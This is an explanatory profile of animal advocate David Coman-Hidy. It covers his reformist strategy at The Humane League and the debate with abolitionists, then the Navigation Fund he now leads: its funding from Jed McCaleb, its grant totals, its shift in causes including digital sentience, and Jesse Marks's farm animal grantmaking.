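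He had already supported reform in his interviews with ACE. In 2016 he said it was hard to imagine a world without speciesism, the practice of giving animals' interests less weight because of their species, unless activists first won specific, limited changes. He expected attitudes to shift as behaviour did. In 2017 he said he hoped THL's example would show grassroots groups that it was okay to be a "welfarist". THL organised volunteers and street protests as radical groups did, but it made modest demands because he thought a narrow demand disrupted the industry more.

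Abolitionists think this is a mistake. One of the best known is the lawyer and philosopher Gary Francione, who discussed the idea in an interview with The Animal Turn. Abolitionists argue that welfare rules leave animals as legal property, so the rules will seldom protect an animal when doing so costs its owner too much. A successful campaign against cages may also reassure shoppers that eggs are now acceptable, and it takes up time that activists could have spent persuading people to give up eggs. Abolitionists say that if using animals is wrong, advocates should ask people to stop.

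ACE's 2020 review contains some evidence for the objection. The broiler campaigns ask companies to use healthier breeds, but these usually grow more slowly, so each bird spends more days on a farm before slaughter. The change helps the bird only if the improvement in each day outweighs the extra days. More hens may also die while farms convert from cages to barns.

It is harder to tell whether reform sustains the industry. Based on the government's cage-free figures, the United States had about 316 million laying hens at the end of 2014 and 307 million at the end of 2025. The flock therefore shrank slightly as cages disappeared, but bird flu also killed many hens in those years. The abolitionists' alternative also lacks good evidence, because ACE found that most studies of attempts to change people's diets rely on participants' own reports of what they eat. Reform is therefore the better-supported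 way to help hens alive now, though this does not settle whether it is morally right for advocates to ask for less than abolition.

Coman-Hidy told ACE in 2019 that he would give up the company campaigns if conclusive evidence showed that they harmed animals, which he thought very unlikely. He would also give them up for a more promising programme, for instance if food technology made it feasible to replace animal products and THL could help.

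He liked campaigns partly because their results were easy to measure, since a company either signs or refuses. The figure he valued most in 2017 was the share of hens still in cages, because it described actual animals. But he called strategy "more art than science" and did not think campaigners could learn from a study when to make a particular move against the broiler industry. He also suspected that foundations undervalued grassroots work because its effects are hard to measure. For example, some of THL's former activists had gone on to work for other groups, a benefit that would not appear in a count of THL's own victories.

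He wanted more of that training and wanted the movement to work on fish welfare. In 2017 he suggested starting with how fish are slaughtered, because better methods already existed and inspectors could check that they were used without trusting the farmer. He also wanted more ballot initiatives, and said in 2019 that a shift towards political work would have to come at some point "if we're serious about winning".

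## What does he do at the Navigation Fund?

Coman-Hidy is president of the Navigation Fund, a large funder of the kind he had to persuade to pay for his campaigns at THL. The fund gives money to several causes, including farm animals, and hires specialists to choose the grants. His deputy, Andrea Gunn, is the fund's executive vice president and had the same title at THL.

### McCaleb's money

The fund has formally existed since 2022, but it had almost no money that year. It filed only the brief notice that the US tax authority accepts from very small charities, according to Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, a profile built from tax records. In 2023 it received $1.309 billion through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for wealthy donors. The wiki editor Eevee writes in *The Navigation Fund* that the fund's money came from Jed McCaleb and that it launched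 in November 2023.

The first leaders were Coman-Hidy, Gunn, Seemay Chou and Randall O'Reilly. Chou, a biologist, chairs the board. She is also president of the Astera Institute, a science organisation that she co-founded with McCaleb, according to Astera. O'Reilly left the board in July 2024. That year's tax filing does not list McCaleb as a director.

Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, which draws on the 2024 filing, lists Coman-Hidy as full-time president with pay of $360,904. The fund paid him $80,062 in 2023, so he probably joined the payroll in the last few months of that year. The podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp still introduced him as being from the fund in its *2025 Highlights*, released at the start of 2026, so he probably still holds the post in late 2026.

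### How much the fund gives away

The reported figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Eevee's entry gives an aim of $20 million a year across all causes, but the title of the announcement it cites, a 2023 forum post by Vincent Weisser, gives $20 million a year for AI safety alone. Weisser's post is earlier and more specific, so the figure was probably the planned budget of a single programme.

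Actual giving started much lower. The fund made only two grants in 2023, worth $4.1 million together. It paid $1.75 million for criminal justice work to Vanguard Charitable, which manages donors' accounts, and $2,375,000 to Food System Innovations. The fund reported supporting 17 farm animal groups with $2 million and five climate groups with $375,000, which together equal exactly what Food System Innovations received. The fund therefore seems to have paid its first grantees through intermediaries.

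In 2024 it granted $35.1 million, again in only nine grants. Grantable's *Climate Change Grants* puts the median at $70,000, so at least five of the nine were for that amount or less, and at most four made up almost all the money. Some of those larger grants probably also went to intermediaries, so far more than nine groups likely received money in the end.

The fund had $1.289 billion in assets at the end of 2024. It earned $19 million from investments that year and spent $39.3 million in total, so it was drawing slightly on its capital. Its grants for the year were less than 3% of its assets.

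By 2026, The Navigation Fund's *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems* put the fund's grants at over $60 million a year, which would be nearly 5% of its 2024 assets. The fund also advises other donors and regrants their donations to recipients it chooses. Its home page does not separate this money from McCaleb's. The title of a 2025 podcast episode calls it a "$100M fund", but its assets are about thirteen times that amount and its yearly grants are smaller.

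### From five causes to three

The fund launched with five causes. *The Navigation Fund*, a mid-2025 notice for researchers from My Research Connect, also lists five, but one is different. The fund's home page in 2026 lists three.

| Cause | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animal welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal justice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
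| Open science | Yes | Yes | Moved to Astera |
| Artificial intelligence | Safe AI | Digital sentience | Moved to Astera |

The fund's grants page also mentions work on nuclear safety, as quoted in Granted AI's listing, *Navigation Fund*. The listing still describes the fund as a source of money for AI safety, but it carries a warning that it may be out of date, and the fund's own list of causes does not include AI safety.

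The fund has also changed its aims within the causes it kept. In 2023 it wanted to reform the American criminal justice system to make it fairer and safer. It now speaks of "transforming" the system, supports decarceration, and looks forward to a future that does not rely on prisons. This is much more radical, and closer to abolishing prisons than to the limited demands Coman-Hidy favoured in his campaigns for hens.

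Open science means making research, data and scientific tools freely available. One of the fund's grants in this area went to 2i2c, which provides computing services for researchers. The grant was about $1.5 million over two years for product managers and business development, according to 2i2c's *Financial support from The Navigation Fund*. Young organisations usually struggle to find donors for such jobs, so the grant is a good example of the overlooked work the fund says it looks for. The programme has since closed to new proposals, and Grantable's *Open Science Grants* directs applicants to Astera, where the work continues.

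### AI, from safety to sentience

The fund's plans for AI were vague at launch. It said it would "explore opportunities" to make AI benefit people, and it advertised for a programme officer. The 2024 filing lists programme officers for criminal justice, farm animals and open science, but none for AI.

By mid-2025 the fund had replaced safe AI with digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally. Work on AI safety is mostly about protecting people from AI, while work on digital sentience is about whether people might harm AI systems. Digital sentience is closer to animal advocacy, because both involve deciding how to treat beings whose inner lives are hard to know.

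That year the fund joined Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, in the Digital Sentience Consortium. The consortium offered researchers one to two years' salary to study whether AI systems could be conscious or have a welfare of their own. Most places were for technical fields such as computer science and neuroscience, but Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* also invited outstanding legal scholars and social scientists. A second scheme, described in Longview's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, paid living costs for people who wanted to move into the field. The partners also invited bids for practical projects, and Longview's *Request for Proposals* allowed the money to be used to found new organisations. Separately, the Navigation Fund helped to endow New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and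 Policy, which studies the moral status of animals and AI systems.

The fund has since transferred its digital sentience work to Astera. Neither organisation has given a detailed reason, but *Sharpening Astera's focus*, an article by Astera's founders (McCaleb and Chou, 2026), suggests one. It says that Astera will concentrate on biological and artificial intelligence and on the use of AI in the life sciences, partly because the founders know these areas well. The transfers fit that focus, since they leave Astera with the technical subjects and the Navigation Fund with causes that depend more on advocacy and politics.

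Astera is also a slightly awkward home for this work. McCaleb leads its research into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Astera has the expertise to judge whether such systems might be sentient, but concluding that they are could be inconvenient for its own research. McCaleb and Chou do not mention digital sentience in their article, so it is unclear how much priority Astera will give it. Longview, meanwhile, invited a new round of applications in 2026.

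The Navigation Fund still spends some money on AI through its animal work. It is one of three backers of a pooled fund that helps animal advocates use AI and prepare for its effects, usually with grants of $10,000 to $50,000.

The fund made all of these decisions, and it has a board and a donor with strong interests in AI, so the decisions are weak evidence of what Coman-Hidy personally thinks about AI.

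### What Jesse Marks pays for

Jesse Marks has run the farm animal programme since May 2024. Before that he spent ten years at Animals Australia and five at Mercy For Animals, mostly on campaigns. He explained his strategy in December 2024 in How I Learned to Love Shrimp's *Jesse Marks on becoming a major grant maker, The Navigation Fund*.

He had started by looking at what other funders were doing. A corporate campaign may win a pledge within two to six months, so a donor soon sees a result. A law can take far longer, and Marks had worked on some campaigns that lasted ten years or more. Because the Navigation Fund's backers were willing to wait, he decided to invest in the movement's long-term power, by which he meant its influence over the stories people hear about farming, the number of people it can mobilise, and its ability to win political decisions.

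He also noticed that groups often got stuck between small grants and very large ones. A group with a few employees cannot sensibly spend several million dollars, and may never grow enough to do so unless someone pays for the stage in between. The fund tries to pay for that stage, and it supports organisations that help other groups prepare to grow.

Europe received the most money in 2024. Marks argued that reforms there could spread, because many multinational food companies have headquarters in Europe and EU trade rules could affect how farmers raise chickens in Brazil or shrimp in Vietnam. He planned to give more in Asia and Latin America in 2025, though he was less sure what would work there. In some of these countries, most people buy food at informal markets, where no large company controls the supply, so a campaign like THL's can reach only a small share of the animals.

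The programme's stated mission is to replace industrial animal farming with a food system that does not rely on animals, according to Grantable's *Farm Animal Welfare Grants*. It pursues this mainly by changing the policies of governments, companies and other large institutions. In 2024 Marks was not focusing on efforts to change individual diets or investing heavily in plant-based school meals. He said both areas had excellent projects that he disliked turning away, but that a strategy required him to refuse some good work.

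He was especially interested in young people as future leaders of the movement. The fund later joined Coefficient Giving and Mobius in looking for someone to start and support student groups that advocate for farm animals at leading American universities. The three funders noted that the movement had invested less in campuses over the past decade. Coman-Hidy had begun his career with this kind of work in Boston.

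Funding power is difficult because nobody can count it the way they can count hens outside cages. Marks acknowledged that the movement measured its progress poorly and said he had not yet worked out how to improve this. The programme partly addresses Coman-Hidy's old complaint that foundations undervalued grassroots work, but it lacks some of the certainty he had liked about corporate campaigns.

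Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animals at Coefficient Giving, has given reasons both for and against such risks. In an interview replayed in the highlights of How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he said that funders, including his own organisation, should be more comfortable with projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal. He also thought advocates were wrong to assume that many methods as good as corporate campaigns remained undiscovered, since most tactics in every social movement fail. If he is right, most of the fund's bets will fail too, and the programme will depend on a few large successes. It is too early to expect those, because the fund has made grants only since 2023 and the laws Marks has in mind may take a decade.

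### Coman-Hidy on political work

Coman-Hidy's recent remarks are mostly about politics. In April 2025, as one of five guests on How I Learned to Love Shrimp's *50th Episode Special*, he named the growth of political advocacy as an important change of the previous two years. He thought the movement's next phase would require serious work with legislators and regulators, though corporate campaigns still took most of its money and time.

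His examples had mixed results. The End the Cage Age campaign had not secured an EU ban on cages, but it had shown that the public widely supported one. Many European groups were now turning to their national governments. In the United States, he was most excited by efforts to win public funding for alternatives to meat, because government investment had driven many earlier technologies. Local attempts to ban factory farms had failed, which he said raised important strategic questions, but he still approved of the attempts.

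He also said that two years earlier it would have been easier to raise money for persuading individuals to become vegan than for a new lobbying project, but that he was no longer sure this was true. He partly credited funders for the change, because a few had started to meet lawmakers themselves and had seen what that access could achieve. He had a stake in the matter, since his own fund was one of those paying for political work.

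Later that year he questioned David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown University who has studied the campaigns for gun rights and same-sex marriage. Cole suggested that vegetarianism could be politically useful, because people vote according to their identity and someone who has given up meat is more likely to act for animals. Coman-Hidy found the idea appealing. He said the animal movement had unusually committed activists but no natural community like the gun clubs where the gun lobby found its members, and he wondered whether money could create one.

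He also worried that because most people will not become vegetarian, a movement that makes it a requirement for joining would exclude many who would happily vote to ban battery cages. Cole agreed that the movement needed to be broader. Coman-Hidy's concern is consistent with the fund's decision not to focus on individual diets, although Marks explained that decision as a matter of focus and did not mention the risk of excluding people.

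### Why groups cannot simply apply

Most groups need an invitation to apply to the Navigation Fund. They can fill in an "Introduce Yourself" form on its website or try to meet a programme officer at a conference. The climate team reviews the forms once a quarter and does not answer all of them. Marks said in 2024 that he was slow to respond to the forms he received. A month after he started, he met about 40 people at a four-day conference and had to turn down at least as many others.

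This system favours people who already know the staff or can afford to travel to the right events. A newcomer with a good idea may wait months without learning whether anyone has read the form. The effect is greater in a field with few large donors. Coman-Hidy said on the podcast that the animal movement was small enough for "a dozen people talking about it and trying things out" to change its direction. He meant this as encouragement, but it also shows that much can depend on whether a group knows one of those people.

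The Navigation Fund invites applicants mainly for efficiency, because an open competition makes many groups write long applications that the funder will reject. It asks the groups it invites to fill in a short questionnaire and prefers to read documents they already have. The climate programme makes grants throughout the year so that organisations can get money when they need it. Marks also likes to consider similar projects together. He publishes his priorities and exclusions, which saves unsuitable applicants some time.

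Other philanthropists have chosen open competitions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported on a $10 million open call by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who hoped it would attract new ideas and donors to the reform of public institutions. The Navigation Fund sometimes does the same. It invited researchers worldwide to apply for grants for AI in open science in 2025, and the digital sentience fellowships were also open to applicants.

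Choosing grantees by invitation is easier to defend where the programme officer knows the field well, as Marks does after 15 years of campaigning, than in places that are new to him. He has managed teams in Australia, Romania, Canada, Brazil and Mexico, but he named no country in Asia, where he expected to give more and was least sure what would work. An open call there would take more of his time, but it would reach groups he has never met.
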